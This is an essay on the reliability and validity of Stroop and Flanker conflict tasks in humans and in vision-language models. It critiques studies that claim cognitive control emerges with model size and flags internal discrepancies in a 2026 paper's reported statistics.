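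A hierarchical model can estimate τ and σ separately. Snijder, Tang and colleagues, in *On the Psychometric Evaluation of Cognitive Control Tasks*, build on such work by Rouder and Haaf. Their basic model describes each response time instead of each person's averages. Each person has a typical speed and a personal Stroop effect. The model adds half of that effect on incongruent trials and subtracts half on congruent ones, and whatever remains is trial noise. The personal effects come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The model can use how much each person's times vary from trial to trial to estimate how much of the spread between people is noise, and remove it.

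The model also pulls each person's estimated effect towards the group average. In the simplest case, it multiplies the person's distance from the average by the reliability. With a reliability of .28, someone whose measured effect is 60 milliseconds above average gets an estimate about 17 milliseconds above it.

With two sessions, the hierarchical model estimates how strongly people's true effects in one session correlate with those in the other. In Hedge and colleagues' Stroop data, using one block per session, with 48 trials per condition, the ordinary correlation between sessions is .10 and the hierarchical estimate is .31. With all the blocks, they are .55 and .72. The single-block hierarchical estimate has a 95% interval from −.32 to .82, so 48 trials per condition are too few to establish much about the correlation. The .72 is the estimated correlation between the scores people would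 get with unlimited trials. One person's score from 50 trials is still as noisy as before, however well the model estimates the correlation in the group.

The result also depends on the model used to analyze the data. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* applies a model of how people accumulate evidence to Hedge and colleagues' data and a second data set. The median correlations between sessions were only .13 to .48 for the parameters representing the effect of conflict.

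### Changing the task instead of the analysis

Kucina and colleagues tried to make people differ more. They used large, legible distractors, and in the Flanker task they shifted the row of arrows slightly from trial to trial so that people couldn't fix their attention on one spot in advance. In some versions, a random third of the trials had a second question about the distractor, so someone who blurred their eyes to avoid reading the word would fail it. This keeps p high in the formula p(1 − c).

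In Hedge and colleagues' data, the Flanker task needed 614 trials in total and the Stroop task 520 to reach what Kucina and colleagues count as good reliability. Kucina and colleagues' Flanker task, presented as a video game, needed 72. Their Stroop task with the second question needed 199, or 122 when the words also appeared on the left or right of the screen to create a conflict with the side of the response. A plain Flanker task with the second question needed only 53, so the game format was unnecessary.

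These counts aren't directly comparable with the formula above, because Kucina and colleagues square their reliability figures in the calculation. Their threshold of .9 for good reliability corresponds to a share of stable variance of .81, and their "adequate" .8 corresponds to .64. They warn that their estimates resemble a comparison of trials within one session, and that reliability across weeks will probably be lower. Adding trials helped less than expected because people became more alike with practice.

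Snijder and colleagues redesigned a battery of four tasks, including Stroop but not Flanker, around a theory that distinguishes preparing for conflict from reacting to it. Some versions of each task encouraged preparation and others encouraged reaction, which they expected to bring out larger differences between people. The 128 participants completed 30 online sessions over six weeks, with the second half repeating the first.

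The redesign made no clear difference to the reliability of conventional scores. The Stroop effect's retest reliability was .32 to .34 in the baseline and both other versions. A hierarchical analysis made a much larger difference, raising average reliability across all tasks and versions from .39 to .85.

That increase seems too large to come from removing trial noise alone. In the version that encouraged reaction, the reliability between the two halves of a session was .87, so trial noise made up only about 13% of the variance. Removing it should raise a retest reliability of .33 to about .38 (.33/.87), but the hierarchical estimate was above .75. Other analysis choices, such as using the logarithms of response times or excluding more outliers, must have contributed. Until someone separates these contributions, the .85 is weak evidence that the Stroop effect is a stable trait.

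### How a squared trial works

Burgoyne and colleagues stopped using the difference score. Their laboratory had already tried a response deadline that adapted to each person, which raised retest reliability, measured about six months apart, from .23 to .54 for Flanker and from .46 to .67 for Stroop. They then developed the squared tasks, which Luo and colleagues later gave to VLMs.

In Stroop Squared, a colour word in coloured ink appears above two response options, which are also colour words in coloured ink. The participant has to choose the option whose word names the ink colour of the upper word. If the upper word is RED in blue ink, the correct option is the word BLUE, whatever colour it appears in. The participant must therefore ignore the meaning of the upper word and the ink colours of the options.

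The four types of trial are equally common. In the table, the upper word is always in blue ink, so BLUE is always the right option. The last three columns show what happens if someone consistently uses the wrong features.

| Upper word | Options | Matches word to word | Matches ink to ink | Matches upper word to option ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE in blue | BLUE in blue, RED in red | right | right | right |
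| BLUE in blue | BLUE in red, RED in blue | right | wrong | wrong |
| RED in blue | BLUE in blue, RED in red | wrong | right | wrong |
| RED in blue | BLUE in red, RED in blue | wrong | wrong | right |

Each of the wrong strategies succeeds on exactly half of the trials. A model that cannot read but can match colours would get 50% overall, the same as one that guesses. A model that reverses both rules gets the bottom row right, even though that is supposed to be the hardest type of trial. High accuracy on that type alone doesn't prove that a VLM followed the instruction, so researchers should report accuracy on all four types.

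Flanker Squared works similarly with rows of five arrows. The participant looks at the outer arrows of the upper row and picks the option whose central arrow points the same way. The upper row's central arrow and the options' outer arrows are distractors.

In Stroop Squared and Flanker Squared, people have 90 seconds, gain a point for each correct answer and lose one for each mistake, so a fixed wrong strategy scores about zero. All four types of trial count towards one total, and no easy condition is subtracted from a hard one. In an online study that began with 375 participants, reliability estimated from the agreement between odd and even trials was .93 for Stroop Squared and .94 for Flanker Squared.

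Part of this agreement comes from the time limit. Someone who gets through 60 trials has 30 odd and 30 even ones, and someone who gets through 30 has 15 of each, so the two halves will rank people by speed in the same order even if the test measures only speed. Retest reliability is a better guide, and it averaged .67 across the three squared tasks (the third is based on the position of an arrow). That is good for tests this short but no better than the retest reliability of the Stroop task with an adaptive deadline.

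Without the subtraction, the score also reflects general speed. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* again found the squared tasks reliable, but their common factor correlated more strongly with processing speed than it did in Burgoyne and colleagues' data, and more strongly than older attention tests did. Some of the squared tasks' reliability may therefore come from measuring speed.

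### Why a panel of models reverses the problem

Hedge and colleagues' students could all read, see colours and follow instructions, so they differed little in how they did the task. A panel of VLMs may vary much more, from models that barely read to models that read almost anything. Researchers can also run many more trials on models than on people, because images are easy to generate and models don't get tired. Greater variance between models and more trials make high reliability easy to achieve.

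Suppose the true congruency effects in a panel of models have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a typical model gets 95% of congruent and 75% of incongruent images right. With 100 images per condition, the error variance of the difference in accuracy is (.95 × .05 + .75 × .25)/100, so the standard error is 4.8 points. Reliability is then .91, higher than for any conflict score in Hedge and colleagues' table.

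But the same test could be useless for comparing the best models. Suppose their typical accuracies in the two conditions are 99% and 97%, and their true effects have a standard deviation of only one percentage point. Reliability with 100 images per condition then drops to .20, and reaching .80 takes about 1,560 images per condition. A reliability figure from a broad panel of models doesn't apply to its top ten, so anyone ranking those ten should calculate their reliability separately.

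For a broad panel, the more serious problem is that models can differ reliably in their scores without differing in control. Suppose five models all overcome the word on exactly half of the trials where it interferes (c = .5), and differ only in how often they read the word well enough for it to interfere (p = .2, .4, .6, .8 and 1). Their congruency effects are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percentage points. With enough images, a researcher would get this ranking every time and would conclude that the best reader has the worst control, although all five have the same control.

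Model size could produce a reliable ranking if larger models see, read and follow instructions better, just as age would produce one on almost any test given to a mix of four-year-olds and adults. High reliability is therefore weaker evidence in favour of a Stroop score for VLMs than for students, though low reliability would still count against it.

### What counts as repeating the test

Hedge and colleagues retested students with the same instructions and kinds of stimuli, but a student's mood, attention and memory could change between sessions. A VLM with fixed weights has no comparable changes, so it should give the same answer if it gets the same image and prompt again at temperature zero. The retest correlation would be about 1, which would show only that the software works. To learn about reliability, the researcher has to decide what should change between the first test and the second.

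The obvious way to check the score's reliability is to retest the model on new images, which shows whether the score depends on the particular words, colours and fonts in the first set. Sampling a model's answer to the same image many times reduces random error from sampling, but even a hundred answers are evidence about only that image. Repeated sampling is unnecessary when answer probabilities are available.

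Prompt wording is a separate source of error, and possibly the largest, given how widely Qwen2-VL's scores varied between wordings. A wording can change the ranking of models only if it affects some models' scores more than others, but testing on more images won't correct that error.

Suppose that true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, that changing the prompt shifts each model's effect separately with a standard deviation of 12, and that the error with 400 images per condition has a standard deviation of 3. With one prompt, reliability is 100/(100 + 144 + 9) = .40. Using ten times as many images raises it only to .41, whereas averaging over nine prompts reduces the prompt variance from 144 to 16 and raises reliability to .80. A researcher who estimated reliability by splitting the images from a single prompt into two halves would miss the prompt variance and report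 a value above .95.

Snijder and colleagues distinguish two ways to calculate an intraclass correlation. Consistency measures only whether the order and spacing of the scores stay the same, while absolute agreement also measures whether the values match. If three models have effects of 10, 20 and 30 points with one prompt and 40, 50 and 60 with another, consistency is perfect, but absolute agreement is only .18. Consistency is enough to rank models, but a claim that a model has an effect of 10 points requires absolute agreement.

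Testing another version of a model is the closest equivalent to retesting a person after three weeks. A company may update a hosted model under the same name, and a compressed copy of an open model may answer differently from the original. Score differences between versions count as measurement error if the claim is about a model family, but they may be real differences if the claim is about one exact version. Researchers should at least record the version, the date and the image settings.

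Related models also complicate the number of cases. Students in a psychology study are more or less independent of each other, whereas many VLMs share an image encoder, a language model or training data. If a panel consists of families of m models whose scores correlate ρ within a family, its n models are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. An illustrative panel of 108 models in 18 families of six, with ρ = .6, is worth 27.

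A score can be highly reliable and still reflect differences between only a few model families. If one family reads text well and another reads it badly, a test could separate their members perfectly on every new set of images, but it would still be comparing only two families. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole families, not single models. Repeating the analysis with one model per family, and with each large family left out in turn, would also help show whether the conclusion depends on any one family.

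## Checking whether Stroop and Flanker measure one ability

Even if Stroop scores rank models reliably, the ranking could reflect cognitive control, reading skill or model family. Comparing the scores with those from a second test helps to narrow down which. If the Stroop and Flanker tasks both depend on cognitive control, a person or model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. Luo and colleagues' claim that VLMs have a general control mechanism depends on this kind of agreement.

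### Agreement with the right tests

Convergent validity means that scores agree with other measures of the same ability. Discriminant validity means that they agree less with measures of different abilities. Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues point out in *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?* that cognitive tests of nearly every kind correlate positively with each other, so researchers have to compare correlations between measures of the same ability with correlations between measures of different abilities. (Attentional control is another name for cognitive control.) For example, a correlation of .40 between two control tasks is encouraging if both correlate at .10 with vocabulary, but means little if both also correlate at .40 with vocabulary.

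Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske arranged this comparison as a grid in 1959. Researchers measure at least two abilities, each with at least two methods, and sort the correlations by whether the paired scores share an ability or a method. The table applies the idea to two imaginary panels of VLMs. One ability is handling conflict, scored as accuracy on incongruent trials. The other is plain recognition, such as naming the colour of a row of x's or identifying the middle letter in a row of unrelated letters. The two methods are Stroop images and Flanker images.

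| Pair of scores | What they share | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop conflict, Flanker conflict | ability | .60 | .60 |
| Colour naming, letter finding | ability | .55 | .62 |
| Stroop conflict, colour naming | type of image | .30 | .68 |
| Flanker conflict, letter finding | type of image | .35 | .66 |
| Stroop conflict, letter finding | neither | .15 | .58 |
| Flanker conflict, colour naming | neither | .20 | .59 |

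Campbell and Fiske wanted measures of one ability to correlate well above zero, and more strongly than scores that share only a method or share nothing. Panel A meets these conditions. In panel B, a model's accuracy on incongruent Stroop images predicts its letter finding almost as well as its performance under Flanker conflict, so there is no reason to call what the scores share cognitive control. A researcher who reported only the first row could not tell the panels apart.

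The grid also shows why agreement between a letter Flanker task and a number Flanker task is weak evidence for a general ability. In both, the model has to find the middle of a row, usually in the same layout and with the same answer format, so a model that miscounts positions will do badly on both. Their agreement is closer to an estimate of reliability. Agreement between Stroop and Flanker is stronger evidence, because Stroop requires selecting a feature and Flanker requires selecting a location.

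### Stroop and Flanker scores in people

In 2000, Akira Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students nine tasks and concluded that three related abilities explained the results: switching between tasks, updating working memory, and inhibition (suppressing a habitual response). These abilities correlated with one another at .42 to .63. The Stroop task was one of three measures of inhibition, but the study had no Flanker task. According to Rey-Mermet and colleagues, Miyake and Naomi Friedman later dropped the separate inhibition factor because a general factor accounted for everything the inhibition tasks shared.

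Studies that used both tasks have found much less agreement between them. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) lists twelve Stroop-Flanker correlations from work published between 2004 and 2020. They range from −.05 to .23 and average about .11.

One of the near-zero values comes from a 2018 study by Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer, who gave 289 people two Stroop tasks and two Flanker tasks, among others. They concluded that inhibition is not a single ability. Rouder and colleagues reanalysed the 180 participants who got over 90% of trials right on all four tasks. The colour Stroop task correlated at .02 with a number Stroop task, in which people count the digits in a string such as 444. The letter and arrow Flanker tasks correlated with each other at .07. If even two versions of the same task barely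 correlate, the low correlation between Stroop and Flanker can't be due only to the difference between selecting features and selecting locations.

Hedge and colleagues' data on about 100 students also form a small grid, because each task has one score for response times and one for errors. The last column shows the correlations corrected for noise.

| Pair of congruency effects | Correlation | Corrected |
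|---|---|---|
| Stroop times, Stroop errors | .28 | .51 |
| Flanker times, Flanker errors | .29 | .50 |
| Stroop times, Flanker times | .14 | .25 |
| Stroop errors, Flanker errors | −.01 | −.02 |
| Stroop times, Flanker errors | −.14 | −.21 |
| Flanker times, Stroop errors | −.10 | −.20 |

Scores from the same task correlate modestly, and scores from different tasks barely correlate. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, this looks more like two abilities than one. The comparison is slightly biased because the two scores for each task come from the same trials. The negative correlations may come from caution, as Hedge and colleagues suggest, because caution increases interference in response times and reduces it in errors.

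### How much agreement noise could hide

Noise in either score lowers the correlation between them. Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation, from 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

In Hedge and colleagues' two studies, the average reliability of the time scores was about .49 for Flanker and .63 for Stroop. Correcting for this unreliability raises the observed correlation from .14 to .14/√(.49 × .63) = .25, which still means that the two scores share only about 6% of their variance.

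Rouder and colleagues show that the correction is unstable when reliability is low. They simulated studies with 200 people, 100 trials per condition and a true correlation of .80 between tasks. The corrected estimates ranged from .38 to 1.72, and a tenth of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Estimates from hierarchical models also varied widely, from −.29 to .58 when the true correlation was .20. Rouder and colleagues had hoped these models would settle the dispute, but concluded that nobody can yet tell whether the low correlations come from noise or from a real lack of common variance.

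They explain the difficulty by arguing that people's true effects can't vary much. Presumably nobody truly finds incongruent trials easier than congruent ones, so everyone's true effect is above zero. If the average effect is 60 milliseconds and the true effects are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation can't be much more than 25 milliseconds. Across 24 datasets, they found the familiar ratio of true differences to trial noise, about 1 to 8.

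This ratio implies a reliability of .44 at 100 trials per condition. If both tasks have that reliability, a true correlation of .80 would show up as about .80 × .44 = .35. None of the twelve published correlations is that high. Dividing their average of .11 by .44 gives an estimated true correlation of .25, and even assuming only 50 trials per condition, the estimate is just under .40. These estimates are rough because the studies differ in length and noise, but they suggest that Stroop and Flanker times don't depend very strongly on a shared ability. A modest dependence could easily go undetected in any single study.

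Larger samples give similar results. In *Reliability and Convergence of Conflict Effects*, Whitehead, Brewer and Blais (2020) analysed data from 582 people who did Stroop, Flanker and Simon tasks. In a Simon task, the position of a stimulus conflicts with the side of the correct response. They considered the effects reliable enough, but the correlations between tasks were statistically significant but low. They interpreted this as better support for task-specific control than for a general ability.

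### The case for a common ability

Burgoyne and colleagues argue that the ability exists but the usual tests are too poor to detect it. Their evidence comes from the three squared tasks, which they gave to more than 600 people in two studies. The tasks had an average loading of .70 on a common factor. In a one-factor model, two tasks that each load .70 correlate at .49. The common factor correlated at .81 on average with one based on established attention tests. Their paper answers the same doubts that Rouder and colleagues raise, though it came out a few months earlier, in April 2023. Tsukahara (2025) defends the same position against theories that explain intelligence by mental speed, and argues that control of attention drives performance in a wide variety of tasks.

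Some of the agreement among the squared tasks may come from their shared format, which is again a problem under Campbell and Fiske's grid. The tasks have the same time limit and scoring rule and a similar arrangement of options. Format is less likely to explain the correlation of .81 with established tests, but that correlation could reflect general speed.

Moretti, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Quality over quantity*, kept the subtraction but changed which trials they counted. They gave 195 people a Simon task and a spatial Stroop task. Conflict should be strongest in fast responses and on trials that follow a congruent trial, so they left out slow responses and trials that followed an incongruent one. Reliability improved greatly, and the correlation between the tasks rose substantially. Rey-Mermet and colleagues call this a promising first step, and report that the correlations ranged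 from .11 to .66 depending on trial selection and score type. However, both tasks involve conflict over spatial position, so a similar result with the colour Stroop and Flanker tasks would be more persuasive.

According to Rey-Mermet and colleagues, studies tend to find a common factor when they score only the demanding condition, but not when they remove what that condition shares with an easy one. In a 2024 study by Löffler and colleagues, people's speed on simple choice tasks completely explained the factor meant to represent control. In 2019, Rey-Mermet and others used neutral trials to set each person's response deadline, then compared errors on congruent and incongruent trials. This controlled for differences in caution and largely for differences in general speed, and the tasks showed no systematic correlations.

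In a 2025 reanalysis described in the Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention*, Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer modelled trial noise, speed and accuracy together across several datasets. They found no coherent control factor. They report that the correlations were fairly precise, which makes noise a less convincing explanation for the missing factor than it was in 2023.

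Working memory tests can also fail to converge. Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2025), in *Complex span and the n-back lack convergent validity*, analysed two popular kinds in 1,272 people and found two separate factors with almost no overlap. Burgoyne is also the lead author of the squared tasks, so researchers on both sides of the dispute accept that tests with the same label can measure different things.

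Present evidence doesn't support treating the ordinary Stroop and Flanker effects as interchangeable measures of one human ability. Whether people have some broader control ability is still an open question. A high correlation between the two tasks in VLMs would therefore be a difference from people that needs an explanation.

### What CogBattery's 13 tasks have in common

High correlations are easy to obtain with models. Hou and colleagues scored Stroop and Flanker by accuracy averaged over the conditions rather than by the congruency effect. They then calculated the first principal component of their models' scores across the whole battery, which is the weighted combination of the 13 scores that captures the most variance. It explained 39% of the variance and correlated at .80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

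So the broadest difference between the models is closely tied to size, but size isn't the only factor. When Hou and colleagues removed the part of every score that size could predict, the first component of the remainder still explained 27% of its variance. This remaining pattern could reflect training data, skill at following instructions or a real common ability, and the component alone isn't enough to tell which.

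They also tested whether the usual cognitive categories help to predict scores. They divided the tasks into five groups. The cognitive control group contained Stroop, Flanker and go/no-go (responding to one colour word and withholding the response to another). They left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task, first from the first component of the other 12 tasks, then with the family's scores on other tasks in the same group added. If cognitive control is a distinct ability, adding a family's Flanker and go/no-go scores should improve the prediction of its Stroop score.

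The cognitive groups reduced prediction error by 3.0%, but this was not reliable, with a 95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. Hou and colleagues compared this with all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6% of these reduced error at least as much. Grouping the tasks by response format reduced error by 4.6%, which was not reliable either. When Hou and colleagues replaced the accuracy scores with measures such as the Stroop congruency effect, the cognitive groups made the predictions slightly worse.

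This negative result could mean that the test is too weak, so Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about as distinct as those in people. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of the random groupings matched the true one, which makes the 14.6% fairly informative. But the interval for the reduction in error excluded zero in only 26 of the simulations, so the wide interval in the real data is weak evidence for the negative result.

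The comparison with people is less clear. Among 345 people who had done five of the tasks, correlations between tasks in the same group averaged .16 higher than correlations between tasks in different groups, while in the models they averaged .02 lower. The interval for the difference between people and models runs from −.10 to .37, so the models' scores may not be less grouped than people's. In another cohort of 409 people, the result depended on how Hou and colleagues scored a false-memory task.

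The correlation for one pair of tasks did differ reliably between models and people. Stroop correlated with digit span, a test of repeating digits in order, at .44 in models but only .06 in people. These models' Stroop scores therefore depend a good deal on something that also helps with repeating digits, which is poor discriminant validity in terms of Campbell and Fiske's grid.

### Separating control from size and training

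Hedge and colleagues simulated people doing conflict tasks. When speed and strategy carried over from one task to another, the congruency effects could correlate as strongly as, or more strongly than, when the tasks shared a conflict mechanism. Model size and training could similarly produce a correlation in VLMs by raising scores on both tasks.

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores x and y are related among models with the same value of a third variable z:

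partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose Stroop and Flanker accuracy each correlate at .75 with general capability and have nothing else in common. They then correlate with each other at .75 × .75 = .56, and controlling for capability reduces this to zero. But researchers can't measure general capability directly. If they use log parameter count instead, and it correlates at .80 with capability, each task correlates with log parameter count at .60. Controlling for log parameter count then leaves a partial correlation of (.56 − .36)/(1 − .36) = .31, which would look like evidence of a common control ability even though there is none in the example.

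If larger models really do have better cognitive control, removing the effect of size also removes some of the differences in control. It's therefore better to adjust for the specific skills each task needs. A researcher could predict each model's incongruent accuracy on each task from its accuracy on neutral trials, reading and target finding, and then check whether the prediction errors on Stroop correlate with those on Flanker. These errors should correlate less with performance on a visual task without conflict, such as counting objects.

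Models in the same family share some of their training but can differ in size. In CogBattery, the first component correlated even more strongly with size within families (.84) than across the whole panel. It would be more useful to compare models of the same family and size that differ in one respect, such as the same model before and after instruction tuning.

In a broad panel of models, having too few independent models is probably a bigger obstacle than noise. If 108 related models provide only as much information as about 27 independent ones, as in the earlier example, a correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .15 to .74.

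### Validity standards for AI benchmarks

Similar questions have come up for other AI benchmarks. *Measuring what matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviews 445 language model benchmarks and finds widespread problems in how they define abilities, choose tasks and score answers. It recommends, among other things, that developers define what they want to measure and justify the claim that their benchmark measures it. Sean Trott, Pamela Rivière and Cameron Jones (2026) ask in the title of a workshop paper whether different tasks for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, measure the same thing in language models. Hou and colleagues cite both works for the principle that agreement between tasks and construct validity each need separate evidence, and a large average effect on a Stroop benchmark would not establish either one.

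### Predicting behaviour outside the task

A score is more useful if it predicts something people care about beyond the test. Burgoyne and colleagues report that the squared tasks accounted for 75% of the differences in multitasking ability, after a statistical model had removed measurement noise. This is strong evidence that the scores have practical value, but weaker evidence about control in particular, because multitasking also depends on speed and reasoning. In the same data, control, processing speed and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) together explained all of the differences in multitasking.

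For VLMs, an obvious candidate is the ability to ignore misleading text in photographs, like the dollar signs that made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. CogBattery can't test this because its models read only text. A direct test would use three versions of each photograph: one with no added text, one with an unrelated word, and one with the name of a different object. The model would name the object in each version, and the researcher would measure how much worse it does with the wrong name than with the unrelated word.

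A good Stroop score should predict a small drop, but text bias alone could produce that result, because words are the distractor in both tests. It would be more interesting to find a link with the Flanker score, provided that task uses arrows instead of letters, or a link between the Stroop score and the ability to ignore an irrelevant object in a photograph without text.

The prediction also has to be better than one based on general capability alone. If Stroop scores and resistance to misleading text correlate at .50 across models, and each correlates at .70 with performance on ordinary visual benchmarks, their partial correlation controlling for benchmark performance is only about .02. For someone choosing a model to read street scenes, the Stroop score would then add almost nothing to the ordinary benchmark results.

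## Testing whether larger models resolve conflict as people do with more time

People get better at ignoring a conflicting word or arrow when they have a little more time. A VLM can't take longer over a one-word answer, but some VLMs are a hundred times larger than others. Luo and colleagues argue that accuracy changes with model size much as human accuracy changes with processing time, and they take this as evidence that cognitive control has emerged in large models. Their argument depends on whether the curves for model size and human processing time have the same shape for the same reason, not on whether Stroop and Flanker scores correlate.

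### Making people answer before they are ready

In an ordinary Flanker task, people choose when to respond, and most wait until they have resolved the conflict. Lee, Sellers and colleagues (2025), in *The forced-response method*, fixed the response time instead. Two rectangles filled up over two seconds, and participants had to press a key at the moment the rectangles were full. A row of five arrows appeared at an unpredictable point in the last second, and the key had to match the direction of the middle arrow. Processing time is the time between the appearance of the arrows and the keypress. If the arrows appear at 1,700 milliseconds and the person responds at 2,020, the processing time is 320 milliseconds.

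The analysis covered 126 people, who each did 480 trials.

| Processing time | Congruent trials | Incongruent trials |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 200 ms | chance (50%) | chance (50%) |
| 236 to 415 ms | rising | below chance, lowest at 367 ms |
| 750 ms | 96.4% | 91.2% |

The gap between the two curves was largest at 391 milliseconds, at 44.9 percentage points. Guessing can't explain the dip below 50%, so the flankers must have determined more of the answers than the middle arrow did. The ordinary task misses nearly all of this, because when the same people could respond whenever they liked, only about 2% of their responses on incongruent trials came before 391 milliseconds.

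The result doesn't seem to depend on how well people kept to the signal. About 68% of responses came within 100 milliseconds of it, and the lowest point stayed near 367 milliseconds whether Lee and colleagues used a strict or a very loose criterion for being on time.

In a reply with the same main title, *The forced-response method*, Poth and Krause (2025) point out that Poth found the same dip in 2021 with Flanker and spatial Stroop tasks, and that others had found it earlier in eye movements. They interpret the dip as a short period in which the stimulus drives the response and overpowers control. On this interpretation, the evidence for control is the recovery that follows. They also warn that time pressure may put people in a special state of alertness, so the curve might not describe how people respond at their own pace.

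### Using model size in place of time

Luo and colleagues had no way to vary a VLM's processing time, so they plotted accuracy against the logarithm of parameter count. Their open models had between 1 and 110 billion parameters. The 2,220 trials consisted of 84 standard Stroop images, 360 standard Flanker images with letters or numbers, and 1,776 squared images, in which the response options also contain a conflict. Every trial offered two answers. The table gives their description of the results, with approximate sizes.

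| Parameters | Standard tasks | Squared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 billion | near-perfect on congruent trials, near zero on incongruent | chance on both |
| 3 to 30 billion | near-perfect on congruent trials, below chance on incongruent | mostly chance on both |
| About 100 billion | near-perfect on both | fairly high on fully congruent trials, below chance on fully incongruent |

They interpret the two columns as different parts of the human curve. The squared tasks are harder, so the available model sizes cover only the early part, from guessing to the dip. On the easier standard tasks, the same sizes cover the later part, from the dip to recovery.

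The smallest models, at the bottom of the standard column, don't behave like people with very little time. Such people guess on both kinds of trial, whereas these models did almost perfectly on congruent trials and terribly on incongruent ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that small models may have a strong bias towards one kind of information, such as colour. But a bias towards colour would help with naming the ink, so in the Stroop task the bias would have to be towards the word. A model that used the shortcut of always reading the word would get every congruent trial right and every incongruent trial wrong, producing the deepest possible dip.

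The study also had 238 control trials, in which models identified things such as single words, plain colours and central characters. Overall accuracy was 85.33%, which Luo and colleagues describe as at or near ceiling. If these questions also had two options, a model that could identify 71% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 85%. An average over 108 models doesn't show which of them failed. In the controls for the squared tasks, models had to identify what was on the left or right, so these trials didn't test whether a model could apply the squared rule (match this word's ink to that word's meaning) when nothing conflicted.

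A more basic problem with treating size as time is that comparing a small model with a large one is more like comparing a child with an adult than comparing one person at two moments. A person has the same eyesight, vocabulary and understanding of the instructions at 300 milliseconds as at 700. A model with 3 billion parameters and one with 100 billion may differ in all three, because they often differ in training data, image encoder and instruction tuning as well as size.

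A larger model is like a person with more time in that it usually does more computation for each token and has more layers in which to do it. But models that write out their reasoning also differ in how many tokens they produce. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) compared VLMs with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gave shorter responses, with or without a thinking mode. If the number of tokens is the better measure of time, larger models take less time.

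Size also doesn't improve performance equally on all tasks said to measure control. In Hou and colleagues' text battery, none of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters made a false alarm in the go/no-go task, while people had a false alarm rate of 21.4%. But in the Stroop task, these models answered with the word more often than people did.

### The 2026 revision and its tables

In February 2026, the researchers published a revised version of the study with 47 models and a wider range of images. Besides Stroop and Flanker images, it included photographs with a false label on the object, pictures whose label contradicted one of the object's properties (a fancy cake labelled "plain"), and scenes that contradicted general knowledge, such as a dolphin in the mountains. For some of the labelled photographs, the researchers used an image generator to add a wrong label and then replace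 only the wording, so the congruent and incongruent versions were closely matched.

The researchers also drew stronger conclusions. They now described parameter count as an established proxy for the capacity to resolve conflict, and they argued that the dip rules out shortcuts because larger models got worse on the hardest trials instead of steadily improving.

The table of results gives these figures for the classic tasks in their standard form:

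| Task | Congruent | Incongruent | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, name the colour | 96.8% | 93.1% | 3.7 points | .15 |
| Stroop, read the word | 95.3% | 93.8% | 1.5 points | .66 |
| Flanker, letters | 87.3% | 86.0% | 1.3 points | .32 |
| Flanker, numbers | 85.9% | 82.4% | 3.5 points | .015 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. But the paper's text describes robust congruency effects across all tasks and reports a gap of .43 to .45 for Flanker-style conflicts. With 47 models, the letter result implies a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 4 points, so a gap of more than 40 points can't describe the same data.

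There are other discrepancies:

- The text gives a mean congruent accuracy of .852 for the standard tasks. All ten congruent figures in the table are higher than that (the lowest is .859), so no average of them could be .852.
- The text reports t = 13.98 and p = 3.6 × 10⁻²⁵ for the standard tasks. These values fit about 100 pairs of scores. With 47 pairs, the same t gives a p value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.
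- The stated total of 4,410 tasks equals the total for the three realistic categories alone, which leaves no room for the Stroop and Flanker images.

One possible explanation is that some of the numbers in the text come from the earlier, larger panel, which did show strong Flanker effects. This is a guess that only the researchers can check. The table is more detailed than the text, so it is probably the better guide to the 47 models.

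If so, most of these models aren't in a dip on the standard tasks. A model that scores below 50% loses at least 50 points from a perfect score, and the average loss on incongruent colour-naming trials was only 6.9 points. So at most 6 of the 47 models can have scored below chance on those trials, and at most 13 can have done so on the Flanker letters. In the 2025 version, however, Luo and colleagues reported that most models scored below chance on incongruent standard trials.

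The same table contains better evidence of control than the dip. Models got about 93% of incongruent Stroop images right when asked for the colour and about 94% when asked for the word. When the two questions were compared on the same images, 37 of 43 models did about equally well on both. A model with a fixed preference for words or colours couldn't do well on both questions, so the instruction must have determined which feature the models reported. Models were less balanced on labelled photographs, where 35 of 47 did better when asked for the text, with average accuracies of 82.0% for text and 72.1% for objects.

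### When the wrong option looks like the target

Whether below-chance accuracy rules out a shortcut depends on the shortcut. In a fully incongruent trial of Stroop Squared, the upper word might be RED in blue ink. The right option is then BLUE in red ink, because its word names the upper word's ink. The wrong option is RED in blue ink, an exact copy of the upper word.

A model that picks the option that looks most like the target will get every fully incongruent trial wrong. It will get every fully congruent trial right, because there the option that copies the target is the correct answer. The model has to see the images well enough to compare them, so a small model with poor vision may only guess, while a larger one finds the copy and picks it. Accuracy on fully incongruent trials then falls from chance to below chance as models get larger, although none has resolved any conflict or even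 understood the rule.

The same property holds for Flanker Squared, where the middle of the right option matches the outer characters of the upper row. The bracketed numbers in the table show how many of the five positions match the upper row.

| Trial type | Upper row | Right option | Wrong option | Picking the look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully congruent | AAAAA | AAAAA (5) | BBBBB (0) | right |
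| Only upper row incongruent | AABAA | AAAAA (4) | BBBBB (1) | right |
| Only options incongruent | AAAAA | BBABB (1) | AABAA (4) | wrong |
| Fully incongruent | AABAA | BBABB (0) | AABAA (5) | wrong |

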